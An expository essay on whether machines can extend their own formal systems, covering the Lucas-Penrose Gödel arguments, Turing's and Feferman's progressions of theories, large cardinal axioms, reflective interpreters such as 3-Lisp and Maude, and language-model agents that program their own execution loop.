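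In reply to Turing's 1950 article, Lucas argued that he only had to beat one machine at a time. The mechanist has to name one machine and stick to it, and Lucas then finds something it can't do. Having the machine add Gödel sentences automatically doesn't help, because the rule for adding them belongs to a larger system with a Gödel sentence of its own.

The problem with step 3 is that the person has to know F is consistent to conclude G. The machine can also prove "If F is consistent, then G", since that is a theorem of F. Lucas saw this problem and argued that people may reasonably assert their own consistency because they reject contradictions when they find them, won't assert just anything, and can resolve to remain consistent. He described people as "not so much inconsistent as fallible". But the mathematicians who worked with sets before Russell's paradox didn't want to contradict themselves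 either. Resolving to remove contradictions doesn't show that none are left, and a machine could follow the same policy.

Knowing that a system is consistent can be very hard. Koellner gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search through the whole numbers never finds a counterexample. If there were a counterexample, Peano arithmetic could verify it, and the enlarged system would be inconsistent. The enlarged system is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote this in 2018, nobody knew whether it was. Someone who could determine the consistency of every system could answer every question of this form, which no machine can do. Lucas can't assume that people can do this, because that would assume his conclusion.

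Lucas also considered a trial-and-error machine that provisionally adopts unproved sentences. He claimed that one could find a Gödel sentence for its whole procedure. But the result he cites applies only if some program can list the added sentences, and this need not be true of the sentences that such a machine keeps permanently.

Lucas's last reply was that a machine which takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine, with a new part added, while a conscious mind needs no new part. On the multi-machine picture, the mathematician becomes a different machine too. A computer that rewrites its program has the same hardware but a different table of instructions, and one can count that as one machine or two. Lucas said that his thesis was becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery". He allowed that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin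 to have a mind of its own, but said that it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. So he didn't rule out that people could build something that changes its own formal system.

Logicians have largely rejected the argument, according to the preface to *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), a special issue of *Studia Semiotyczne* on the dispute. In the main essay, Stanisław Krajewski argues that anyone who applied Lucas's method systematically would become inconsistent.

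### Penrose's new argument

In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose concludes more carefully that human mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" (*sound* means that it yields only truths) to find mathematical truth. As Gödel had said, they might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose finds this far-fetched, because such an algorithm would have to handle mathematics that goes beyond the usual axioms of set theory and played no role in our ancestors' survival. That makes the algorithm seem unlikely but doesn't show that it is impossible.

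The book also contains an argument meant to close this gap, which Penrose (1996) restated in a reply to critics. "I am F" is short for "F captures all the methods of proof that humans can in principle use". A mathematician who sees a description of F reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I am F. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added axiom "I am F".
2. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
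3. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F. If I am F, then F′ can derive it as well.
4. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The mathematician only has to suppose that she is F, but step 1 relies on her knowing that her methods are sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers stated this premise as "We know that we are sound" and argued that it leads to a contradiction by itself. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if one considers only claims that a particular program never halts.

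That reply hasn't persuaded the logicians who tried to make the argument precise. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro finds that the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, one that also applies to sentences about truth. Such a notion leads to paradoxes like "this sentence is not true" and makes Penrose's premises inconsistent. In *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

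Copeland draws attention to a passage late in the book where Penrose concedes that his arguments "can be applied equally well against an oracle-machine model". An *oracle machine* is a Turing machine with an extra component that supplies answers no Turing machine can compute, such as whether any given program halts. The arguments also apply to a machine whose oracle answers halting questions about the first kind of oracle machine, and so on. Penrose calls this conclusion "rather alarming" and suggests that the mind might not match any oracle machine but might not be more powerful than all of them either. Copeland replies that the argument applies again wherever Penrose draws the boundary.

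Turing had already shown in 1939 that his incompleteness argument works for oracle machines, as the article *Alan Turing* points out. The difficulty therefore arises for any reasoner, computable or not, that tries to establish the soundness of an exact description of everything it can prove.

### What logic can say about each half

Koellner's formal analysis starts with generous assumptions about the idealized mathematician. She knows every logical truth, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. She knows whatever follows from what she knows, she knows only truths, and whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it. Together with axioms for arithmetic and truth, these assumptions form a system called EAT. The more abilities she has, the easier it should be to prove that she surpasses every machine, so if the proof still fails, that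 is a serious problem for Lucas and Penrose.

The logician William Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. Three related claims about machines need to be kept apart:

- Some machine lists exactly what she can prove. Reinhardt showed that this is consistent with EAT.
- She can prove that some such machine exists. Timothy Carlson showed in 2000 that this is also consistent with EAT.
- She can prove of a particular machine that it lists exactly what she can prove. Reinhardt showed that this contradicts EAT.

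So she could know that she is a machine without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted the first claim had refuted only the third.

Penrose's new argument needs a richer system, where truth and provability also apply to sentences that mention truth and provability. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) analyzes the argument in such a system, called DTK. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable, but Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. This remains true under stronger principles about what the mathematician can prove.

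These results show that the principles leave open whether the mind is a machine, so they are not evidence that it is one. Koellner is also skeptical of the terms in which people have posed the question. Other kinds of evidence might help. Gödel thought it conceivable that brain research would one day establish empirically that the brain is a Turing machine, and Feferman notes that none of the arguments against mechanism rules this out.

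### Consequences for switching systems

None of these arguments identifies a change of formal system that a mathematician can make and a machine can't. A mathematician who trusts F can add the axiom that F is consistent, and so can a program, though neither has a proof of it in F. If people have an advantage, it must lie in their grounds for trusting F or in how they choose which system to try next. Lucas and Penrose assume this trust without explaining it.

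The dispute also leaves out most of what mathematicians do when they change systems, because it concerns which theorems somebody could prove in unlimited time. Gauss's sign for congruence added no theorems in the old language, and Robinson's rule of inference didn't change the theorems either. Feferman objects that the debate confuses how the mathematical mind works with everything it can prove, as if a linguist tried to explain speech by listing all possible sentences.

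Feferman also questions the assumption that the language stays fixed. The principle of induction says that if 1 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every positive whole number has it. In Peano arithmetic this covers only properties that can be defined in the system's own language. Mathematicians apply it to any meaningful property, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Feferman therefore suggests that a finite number of open-ended principles might govern all mathematical thought while its vocabulary keeps growing. He calls the idea "rather speculative". A program could work this way too, by storing the principle with a blank for the property and filling it in as new concepts arrive. It would still need a way to find those concepts and to tell whether they make sense.

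## Can a machine add axioms that its present system cannot prove?

A program can easily add one such axiom to its system T, namely the sentence Con(T), which states that T is consistent. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths must also believe Con(T).

In his Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939), Turing investigated how far one can get by repeatedly adding axioms that the current system cannot prove. He wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible.

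### Stages after all the finite stages

In modern terms, the procedure runs as follows:

- T₀ is Peano arithmetic.
- T₁ is T₀ plus Con(T₀), T₂ is T₁ plus Con(T₁), and so on for every whole number.
- T_ω has all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest. The letter ω (omega) stands for the first position after all the whole numbers.
- The next stage, ω + 1, adds Con(T_ω).

Every theorem of stage ω is provable at some earlier stage, but stage ω collects the axioms of all the earlier stages in one system, and the procedure can continue from there. Stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow, then their union at ω·2, later ω·3, and much later ω² and ω^ω.

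These positions are *ordinals*, which number the places in a *well-ordering*, a line in which one can't keep stepping back forever. If T₀ proves only truths, so does every later stage. Otherwise, because the stages are well-ordered, there would be a first stage that proved a falsehood. That stage would need a false axiom about the consistency of an earlier stage, but the earlier stages prove only truths and so are consistent.

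Turing's own version started from the logic of *Principia Mathematica* and, at each step, added "if the present system proves *f*, then *f*" for every sentence *f*. Logicians now call this the *local reflection principle*. It includes the system's consistency as the case where *f* is an absurdity such as 0 = 1.

### Why the stages need names

Con(T_ω) has to be a finite sentence of arithmetic, so it can't list infinitely many axioms. It has to describe them through a program *p* that prints them: "no proof from the sentences that *p* prints ends in a contradiction". At ω, *p* has to run through all the finite stages, and at some later limits it has to run through infinitely many stages that are themselves limits. The machine therefore needs a program that names the ordinal it has reached.

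Logicians usually take these names from Kleene's system O, which Philip Welch describes in *Truth and Turing*. In O, 0 is a *notation* for the ordinal 0. If *a* is a notation for some ordinal, suc(*a*) is a notation for the next one. If a program *e* prints an endless series of notations, each further along than the last, then lim(*e*) is a notation for the first ordinal after all the ordinals they name.

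A machine can write out the system T_a for any given notation *a*. Turing called such a method an *ordinal logic*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines the term as any uniform, effective way of assigning a formal system to each effective representation of an ordinal. No program can determine in general whether an expression of the form lim(*e*) is a legitimate notation, because that depends on everything *e* will ever print. Many programs also name the same ordinal, and it matters which one the machine uses.

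### Turing's completeness theorem

Consider a statement θ of the form "for all *n*, P(*n*)", where a machine can check P(*n*) for any given number. Fermat's last theorem has this form if each *n* encodes a possible counterexample. Turing proved that for every true statement of this kind, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose system proves it. This sounds as if a short climb gets around Gödel's first theorem, at least for statements of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives the proof in modern terms:

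1. Write a program *e* that, given *n*, checks P(0), P(1) and so on up to P(*n*). If they all hold, *e* prints the usual notation for *n*. If one fails, *e* prints suc(lim(*e*)). By Kleene's recursion theorem, *e* can use its own text in this way.
2. If θ is true, *e* prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Then lim(*e*) is a notation for ω, and suc(lim(*e*)) is a notation for ω + 1.
3. If θ is false, *e* prints suc(lim(*e*)) from some point on. The system for lim(*e*) then includes the system for suc(lim(*e*)), which has the axiom that the system for lim(*e*) is consistent. So the system for lim(*e*) proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
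4. Therefore, if the system for lim(*e*) is consistent, θ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this.
5. The system for suc(lim(*e*)) has that consistency as an axiom, so it proves θ.

The consistency statements from the finite stages play no part in this proof. Torkel Franzén pointed out in *Progressions of theories*, a posting to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, that one can avoid going through the stages by describing the starting system's axioms in an unusual way. For example, let the axioms be "those of Peano arithmetic, and also 0 = 1 if P fails for some number". If θ is true, these are exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic. But the sentence stating that the system *so described* is consistent directly implies θ.

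A machine can compute Turing's notation from any θ, but if θ is false, the resulting system is inconsistent and proves everything. To know that the notation for Fermat's last theorem is legitimate, the machine has to know that *e* never finds a counterexample, which is the theorem itself. Turing's completeness theorem therefore moves the difficulty from finding a proof to choosing a notation. Turing saw this and wrote that his theorem was "of no value".

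Turing still thought ordinal logics were useful for separating the mechanical steps of a proof from those that need intuition. With a complete ordinal logic, the only non-mechanical steps would be judgments that particular expressions name ordinals.

### Good notations and rigged ones

Turing also hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the first stage that proves it. That works only if the theorems of a stage depend on the ordinal and not on the notation used for it, a property he called *invariance*. He showed that for almost any reasonable system of notations, an ordinal logic can't be both complete and invariant.

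In one case of his argument, suppose the logic is invariant and some sentence B is provable at stage ω + 1 but at no finite stage. For any machine M, one can write a notation that names ω + 1 if M never prints a 0, and some finite number if it does. The system for this notation proves B exactly when M never prints a 0. A program could then find out whether any given machine M ever prints a 0 by running M while searching for a proof of B in that system. Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so an invariant logic can have no such B.

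Turing's remedy was to pick one notation for a large ordinal and use only the stages below it. A standard choice is ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, because every smaller ordinal has a unique expression as a sum of powers of ω. Logicians have since used such notations to classify the theorems of Peano arithmetic and stronger systems. The drawback, which Turing noted, is that a single system contains everything provable at these stages.

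Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024) report in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* that nobody has a general definition of a good notation. They discuss a simple example by Georg Kreisel of what such a definition has to exclude. In his example, the whole numbers are in their usual order, except that all numbers after the first counterexample to θ come in reverse. If θ is true, nothing is reversed, but if θ is false, one can step back forever through the reversed part. Assuming that induction works along this order therefore amounts to assuming θ. By contrast, Gerhard Gentzen's proof in the 1930s that Peano arithmetic is consistent uses induction along the standard ordering for ε₀, which nobody designed to build in the conclusion.

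Kreisel's ordering is already easy to compute, so requiring the ordering to be easy to compute doesn't exclude his example. Beklemishev and Pakhomov also considered orderings that finite automata (machines with fixed, finite memory) can recognize, and concluded that this approach fails too. A programmer can give a machine the usual notation for ε₀, but not yet a general test for finding further notations that are equally good.

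### Feferman's theorem

Turing wanted to cover statements of the form "for every *m* there is an *n* such that R(*m*, *n*)", where a machine can check R. An example is the statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Local reflection doesn't prove all such truths, whatever notations one chooses. Each of its axioms has the form "if T proves *f*, then *f*". If T proves *f*, the axiom adds nothing to T. If T doesn't, the axiom follows from the true statement that no number encodes a proof of *f* in T, which has the simpler form "for all *n*, P(*n*)". So the progression proves only what follows from T₀ and the true statements of that simpler form, and some truths of the kind Turing wanted don't follow from these.

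In 1962 Feferman got past this limit with the *uniform reflection principle*. For every property φ definable in arithmetic, it adds the axiom "for every number *x*, if T proves φ(*x*), then φ(*x*)". A system can prove each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and even prove that it can prove each of them, without proving that φ holds for all numbers. Adding uniform reflection makes that general statement provable. Feferman showed that repeating this addition along suitable notations makes it possible to prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

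His proof is notoriously intricate. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler one:

1. From any sentence φ of arithmetic, construct a tree of attempts to refute φ. The tree has an endless branch exactly if φ is false. Then arrange its nodes in a line, with each node after all of its descendants. The line is a well-ordering exactly if φ is true.
2. Add to Peano arithmetic the principle that induction works along this line. The result proves φ.
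3. Repeat uniform reflection along the line, and then once more. This proves the induction principle, because at each point reflection turns separate proofs about all the earlier points into one general statement.

They also used the construction to find how many steps are necessary, which depends on how often the sentence alternates between "for every" and "there is". If φ is true, begins with "for every" and has 2*n* + 1 alternating blocks of these quantifiers, an ordering of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough. That makes two steps for Turing's statements of the form "for all *x*, P(*x*)", and ω + 1 steps for three blocks. Every truth of arithmetic therefore has a proof at some stage below ω^ω, whereas Feferman's original bound was ω^(ω^(ω+1)). The bound of ωⁿ + 1 cannot be lowered for *n* ≥ 1, because some true sentence with only 2*n* blocks has no proof along any ordering of length ωⁿ or less. These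 figures are for arbitrary computable orderings that Peano arithmetic can prove to be linear. With Kleene's notations, the new upper bound is ω^(n+1) + 1.

Pakhomov and colleagues regard any such bound as a negative result, because the number of steps needed to prove a sentence then doesn't measure the sentence's strength. A rigged ordering can make any arithmetical truth provable early. For a machine, Feferman's theorem has the same drawback as Turing's, since recognizing that the ordering is legitimate is at least as hard as recognizing that φ is true.

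Feferman also showed that some individual paths through O lead to all the truths of arithmetic. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such path has even a Σ¹₁ definition, and Σ¹₁ definitions can specify far more than programs can.

### Making earlier stages approve later ones

The machine could avoid rigged notations by following an *autonomous* progression, in which it may use a new stage only after a stage it has already reached proves that the new stage's notation names an ordinal. *Busy beavers gone wild* (2009) recommends this restriction over following one branch of O. The machine starts with T₀ and searches the proofs of every system it has admitted. When it finds a proof that *b* is a notation, it admits T_b and searches that system's proofs as well.

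This blocks Turing's trick, because a proof that his notation is legitimate would already establish θ. It also answers an objection from another posting in the same discussion, that a stage expresses part of our mathematical knowledge only if we know that its index is a notation for an ordinal. The machine now has a proof that the index is such a notation, provided that the earlier systems are sound.

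Proofs in arithmetic alone can't guarantee that stepping back along an ordering always comes to an end. Beklemishev and Pakhomov cite another of Kreisel's examples, an ordering along which one can step back forever, although Peano arithmetic proves induction along it for every property definable in arithmetic. The nonempty sets with no first element can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, so induction for definable properties doesn't rule them out. Logicians therefore often study autonomous progressions in systems that also deal with sets of numbers.

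In the best-known case, the systems allow a set only if its definition refers to sets from earlier levels. Mathematicians call this approach *predicative*. It excludes definitions that refer to a collection containing the thing they define, as the definition of Russell's paradoxical set does. According to the encyclopedia article *Proof Theory*, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently found in 1963 that the progression stops at the first ordinal for which no system at an earlier level can justify induction.

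That ordinal is now called Γ₀ (gamma-zero). It is far larger than ε₀, the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α. One can list all the ordinals with this property, then look for those that equal their own position in the list, list these in turn, and continue. Γ₀ is the first ordinal that one can't reach from smaller ones this way. Each stage before Γ₀ proves the legitimacy only of ordinals below Γ₀. Someone looking at the whole progression can see that all ordinals below Γ₀ are legitimate and that Γ₀, as their limit, must be too. But no stage proves the general statement that this argument needs.

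In *Predicativity beyond Γ0*, Weaver disputes that predicative reasoning has to stop at Γ₀. He criticizes the arguments for this limit and develops a method that he says is predicatively valid and reaches much larger ordinals. He and the limit's defenders disagree about which steps a predicativist may take. Whoever is right, the collapse argument applies to any fixed routine for approving stages, so a consistent progression of this kind always leaves some sentence of arithmetic undecided.

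### Axioms that no such routine supplies

Set theorists have gone much further by adding *large cardinal axioms*, each of which asserts that there is an infinite set so large that the usual axioms, ZF with the axiom of choice (ZFC), can't prove it exists. One of the smallest large cardinals is an *inaccessible cardinal*, an uncountable size that one can't reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If such a cardinal exists, the sets that one can build before reaching it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. If ZFC could prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem it can't do unless it is inconsistent.

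Reflection on ZFC gives its consistency but not the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, so set theorists need other reasons to accept that one exists. Some argue that its existence fits the idea of a universe of sets that goes on as far as possible. Gödel argued in 1947 that mathematicians might accept an axiom that isn't evident in itself, much as physicists accept a theory, if it explains a great deal and leads to results that they can verify in other ways.

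In one kind of infinite game, for example, two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set agreed on beforehand. The game is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy. In 1970 Donald Martin assumed that a measurable cardinal, a type of large cardinal, exists, and proved that every such game is determined if its winning set belongs to a class that includes the Borel sets, which are built from simple sets by countably many elementary operations. Five years later he proved the Borel case in ZFC alone, confirming a result that had first been proved with the large cardinal.

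In the late 1980s Martin and John Steel used still larger cardinals, named after Hugh Woodin, to prove determinacy for the *projective sets*, a much wider class. This settles many questions that ZFC leaves open, such as whether every projective set of points on a line has a well-defined length. Woodin showed that, conversely, determinacy for these sets implies that there are models of set theory containing Woodin cardinals. I think this is better evidence for the axioms than the number of questions they settle, because two lines of research with different aims led to the same principles.

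Counting settled questions would favor a rival axiom, Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which states that every set appears in a certain step-by-step construction. It settles the continuum hypothesis, which the known large cardinal axioms do not, and it gives the opposite answer to the question about lengths, implying that some projective sets don't have one. It is also safer, because Gödel proved that adding it to ZF can't introduce a contradiction. Most set theorists still reject it as too restrictive, partly because it rules out measurable cardinals. A machine that scored axioms by safety and by the number of questions they settle would probably choose constructibility. To reach the set theorists' verdict, it would also need some way to judge which answers are right.

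Large cardinal axioms could turn out to be inconsistent. In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt proposed a very strong one, which asserts that there is a structure-preserving map from the universe of sets into itself that moves at least one set. In 1971, Kenneth Kunen proved that this contradicts the axiom of choice. No one has found a contradiction in other large cardinal axioms after decades of use, which is some evidence that they are consistent but not a proof.

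Feferman doubted that mathematicians need axioms beyond ZF to answer important questions. He pointed to Fermat's last theorem, which they proved by trying harder. A machine that fails to find a proof must also choose between adding axioms and searching longer. It can't tell from the failure alone whether its axioms are too weak or its search was too short.

No automated system is known to have proposed a new axiom for arithmetic or set theory and made its own case for accepting it, or to have weighed the existing candidates and adopted one on that basis. Language models can restate set theorists' published arguments, but restating an argument is different from making or weighing one. Proof checkers don't prevent a machine from adding axioms. In Lean, a user or a program can declare a new axiom in one line, and the kernel will accept proofs that use it. The kernel checks that the axiom is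 a well-formed statement, but not that it is true or even consistent with the others.

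## Can a program write itself a new interpreter?

A machine that adds an axiom can keep its interpreter, because the language and the rules of inference stay the same. If it changes the language or the rules, it needs a different interpreter. Turing's universal machine guarantees that a suitable program exists, but a programmer may have to write it.

### An interpreter as data

In Lisp, a programming language John McCarthy designed in the late 1950s, programs are nested lists, and Lisp programs also work on lists. *Reflection and Hyper-Programming in Persistent Programming Systems* (2010) has a three-line example. The first line stores the list `(defun id-fun (x) x)`, the text of a function that returns its input. So far the list is only data, and a program could shorten or reverse it. The second line passes the list to `eval`, a built-in procedure that runs a list as a program. The third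 line applies the new function to 3 and gets 3.

An interpreter is just a longer function. Suppose a toy language has two commands, D for "double" and A for "add one". A Lisp program can put together the following list and pass it to `eval`:

```
(defun run (commands x)
  (cond ((null commands) x)
        ((eq (first commands) 'D) (run (rest commands) (* 2 x)))
        ((eq (first commands) 'A) (run (rest commands) (+ x 1)))))
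```

If no commands are left, `run` returns x. Otherwise it carries out the next command and continues with the rest. Starting from 3, the commands D A D give 6, 7 and 14. The program can insert a line for a new command Q that squares x, pass the longer list to `eval`, and use the new `run` for the remaining commands. The original programmer doesn't need to have anticipated Q. The extra line could come from a search or a language model.

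The new interpreter still runs on top of Lisp's own interpreter, which hasn't changed. Nothing in this example lets the program change how Lisp looks up variables or the order in which it evaluates expressions.

### Smith's tower of interpreters

Brian Cantwell Smith wanted to open up that lower layer too. In his MIT thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), he required that a program be able to get a full description of the state of its own computation at any point, modify that description, and have the computation resume from the modified version. The program must also be able to inspect and modify the procedures that do this in the same way. He built a Lisp dialect called 3-Lisp that meets these requirements.

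3-Lisp starts from a *meta-circular interpreter*, an interpreter for a language written in that same language. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) prints the whole program in less than a page. Its main procedure takes three inputs: an expression, an *environment* (a list of names and their values), and a *continuation* (a function that takes the result and carries on with the rest of the computation). When the user's program calls a *reflective procedure*, that procedure runs at the interpreter's level and receives the call's unprocessed arguments, along with the current environment and continuation.

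An ordinary Lisp procedure cannot work as `if`, because Lisp evaluates a procedure's arguments before running it. If x is 0, the expression `(if (= x 0) 0 (/ 10 x))` would fail with a division by zero before the procedure could choose a branch. A reflective procedure receives the three expressions unevaluated, so it can evaluate the first and then only the branch it needs. 3-Lisp defines `if` this way, so a user could have written this operator, which is usually a fixed part of a language.

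A reflective procedure can do more than choose between branches. Des Rivières defines an escape operator that saves the continuation when called. If code deep inside the computation later throws a value, another reflective procedure ignores the current continuation and passes the value to the saved one, so the program abandons the work in progress. A reflective procedure can also add names to the environment. According to *3-lisp*, an account by a programmer who got Smith's code running again, it can even start a modified version of the system's main loop instead of returning, so that an interpreter the program created takes control.

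The interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so another copy has to run it, and a third copy has to run that one. Smith defines 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of such copies and shows that a finite machine can implement it. Des Rivières explains that this works because almost every level is "boring", meaning it only ever processes the interpreter's standard code. An ordinary processor, which he calls G, can run a program directly as long as none of the user's code has to run at the interpreter's level. When G reaches a reflective procedure, it can start over with one real copy of the interpreter between itself and the program, and add further copies if the program reflects on its own reflection. It is faster to construct the state the extra copy would have had if it had been running all along. Moving back down a level is harder, because the user's code may have left a "time bomb" at the higher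 level that goes off later. Each extra level tends to slow the program by orders of magnitude.

G and about 35 primitive operations stay fixed. The interpreter program also doesn't expose error handling, input and output, or memory management.

3-Lisp also lacks a description of what its expressions mean. Smith separates what symbols stand for from what a machine does with them. He needed a theory of both to design the language, but he observes that the code made only the second explicit. A 3-Lisp program can therefore change how an expression is processed, but it has no account of meaning to check the change against. This is like being able to change a formal system's rule of inference without being able to tell whether the new rule is sound.

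### Maude and MeTTa

Maude, a language that José Meseguer and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, takes a more mathematical approach. It is based on *rewriting logic*, in which a theory consists of operators, equations, and rules for replacing one expression by another. The MU puzzle fits this format well. Manuel Clavel and Meseguer showed that rewriting logic has a universal theory U, which plays the part of the universal machine. For every finite theory R and expression *t*, U has expressions ⌜R⌝ and ⌜*t*⌝ that describe them, such that:

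R rewrites *t* to *t*′ exactly if U rewrites ⟨⌜R⌝, ⌜*t*⌝⟩ to ⟨⌜R⌝, ⌜*t*′⌝⟩.

U is itself a finite theory, so U can also describe U, which gives a tower like Smith's.

A Maude program can treat the description ⌜R⌝ as an ordinary value. To change rule III of the MU puzzle so that it applies to II, the program edits one part of the description. It then passes the new description to a built-in search function, which finds the path from MI to MII to MU. Another built-in function applies a chosen rule once, so the program can also control the order of the search.

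This program keeps running under its old rules and carries the new theory as data, unlike a reflective procedure in 3-Lisp, which can affect the interpreter that is running it. Full Maude, an extension of the language written in Maude itself, stores its users' theories this way and lets them combine and transform theories in ways that the core language does not offer. The C++ rewriting engine and the few inference rules of rewriting logic stay fixed. Maude also assumes, without checking, that applying a theory's equations always finishes and gives the same result in any order, but a program that edits equations can make this assumption false.

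MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk, is the language of OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel that aims to build general machine intelligence. MeTTa keeps programs and knowledge in one store, the Atomspace. A function definition is an entry such as `(= (double $x) (* 2 $x))`. To evaluate `(double 3)`, the interpreter looks for an entry whose left side matches, then continues with the right side. A program can add and remove entries while it runs, including the ones that define it. Rules of inference can be entries too, so a program can replace them in the same way.

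If a program adds a second definition of `double` and leaves the first in place, MeTTa returns the results of both. This helps when comparing two versions of a rule, but an old rule left in by mistake keeps producing answers. MeTTa's fixed part consists of the matching procedure, a small set of basic instructions, and operations such as arithmetic that programmers write in other languages.

### Language models that write their own outer loop

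In 3-Lisp, Maude and MeTTa, someone or something still has to write the new rules, and a language model can do it. An *agent* is a language model that works in repeated turns, reading files or running commands in between. Normally a fixed program called the *harness* sets the model's input at each turn. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026), the model's output does this instead. The output is a program that does some work, composes the next prompt, calls the model on it, and runs the model's reply.

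O'Connor's language for this, SPELL, is another Lisp dialect. Each program can refer to its own source text, edit it, and use the result as the start of the next prompt. The next program then begins with that text, so running it would repeat every old action, including the call that started the new program, and the agent would loop forever. SPELL prevents this by letting only the last expression in a program have outside effects. Once the model adds something after that expression, the earlier expression becomes inert data.

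O'Connor proves that a model in this position can install any orchestration policy that a program can carry out. In practice, the models used little of that freedom. GPT-5.4, the model he examined most closely, mainly used SPELL to trim its context and chain commands together. It wrote more elaborate programs when the task called for them, such as one that calls the model for three sealed bids and picks the highest. None of the six models O'Connor tried had been trained in SPELL, but each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. An external runtime executes all the SPELL programs, and the models can't change it.

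*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent system that can replace even its own runtime. A language model writes a new component, a compiler checks it, and the system adds it to its description of itself. The system then builds its successor from that description. The current rules stay fixed while it builds the successor, and the revised rules take effect in the next generation. The host computer still provides execution, storage and networking.

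### Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a richer logic

A fixed bottom layer doesn't limit which formal languages a machine can run, as long as that layer is universal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different problem, about how a learner could acquire a richer language than the one it started with. He held that people think in an inner language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this view, the brain can be accurately described at a high level of abstraction as encoding the sentences of a formal language.

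In his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, Fodor argued that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about what it applies to. Someone who learns the word "P" has to arrive at something like "P applies to exactly the things that are G". To form this hypothesis, she must already be able to express G. If the hypothesis is correct, "P" adds nothing that her inner language couldn't already express.

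Fodor applied the same reasoning to logic. Consider a learner whose only logical words are "and", "or" and "not". For three objects *a*, *b* and *c*, she can express "everything is F" as "*a* is F and *b* is F and *c* is F". For an unlimited collection, no finite sentence of this kind covers every object. She can't state the condition under which "everything is F" is true, so she can't form the hypothesis that would teach her the word "everything". Fodor allowed that a mind might acquire a stronger logic by maturing or by accident, but denied that it could do so by learning.

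Much of the argument depends on the idea that a hypothesis must be a definition in words the learner already understands. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi rejected this in 2021. His learner has only the combinators S and K (K*xy* becomes *x*, and S*xyz* becomes *xz*(*yz*)), with no logical words. It observes how some unfamiliar symbols behave, then searches for a term made of S's and K's for each symbol, so that running the terms reproduces the observations. Among terms that work, it prefers those that are short and quick to run.

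Suppose the learner sees three new symbols, T, F and "and", and observes four facts:

- and T T gives T
- and T F gives F
- and F T gives F
- and F F gives F

T and F have to stand for different terms, since otherwise the problem would be trivial. A search that starts with the shortest terms finds T = K, F = SK and "and" = SSK. To check them, apply "and" to any *x* and *y*:

SSK*xy* → S*x*(K*x*)*y* → *xy*(K*xy*) → *xyx*

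If *x* is T, this is K*y*K, which becomes *y*. So "and T T" gives T, and "and T F" gives F. If *x* is F, we have SK*y*(SK), which becomes K(SK)(*y*(SK)) and then SK, which is F. So all four facts hold. The three terms have six letters in total, and no shorter set works. If the learner had seen only the first three facts and found these terms, the terms would also have given it the fourth.

Terms such as K get their meaning only from how they behave with other terms. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, reports an encoding from Piantadosi's paper in which K stands for "false", KK for "true", and SS(K(KK)) for "or". Applied to *x* and *y*, the term for "or" becomes *xy*K. This gives *y* if *x* is "false" and KK if *x* is "true", which is how "or" should behave. Piantadosi treats quantifiers, formal languages, dominance orders and a simple theory of magnetism in the same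 way.

In Fodor's own example, no term can always compute whether everything in an unlimited collection is F, because that would mean answering questions that no program can answer. But a term can carry out the *rules* for "everything", such as the step from "everything is F" to "*a* is F". With such terms, the learner can check proofs in the richer logic, which is all that Lean's kernel does, and can also search for new proofs.

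Piantadosi concedes that the base was universal from the start. Every computable behavior already had a term made of S's and K's before the learner observed anything, so learning has not expanded what the learner can in principle express. Fodor could fairly say that this was his point. But the learner now starts with two rules rather than a stock of ready-made concepts, and must still work to find the right term. I think that is enough to answer Fodor for machines, since any ordinary computer has a universal base.

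The size of the search is a more serious difficulty. Three S's and K's can be combined into a term in 16 ways, ten in about 5 million ways, and twenty in almost 2 quadrillion. The survey notes that researchers usually end up restricting the search to one domain, which makes it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the universal language and how much from the restriction.

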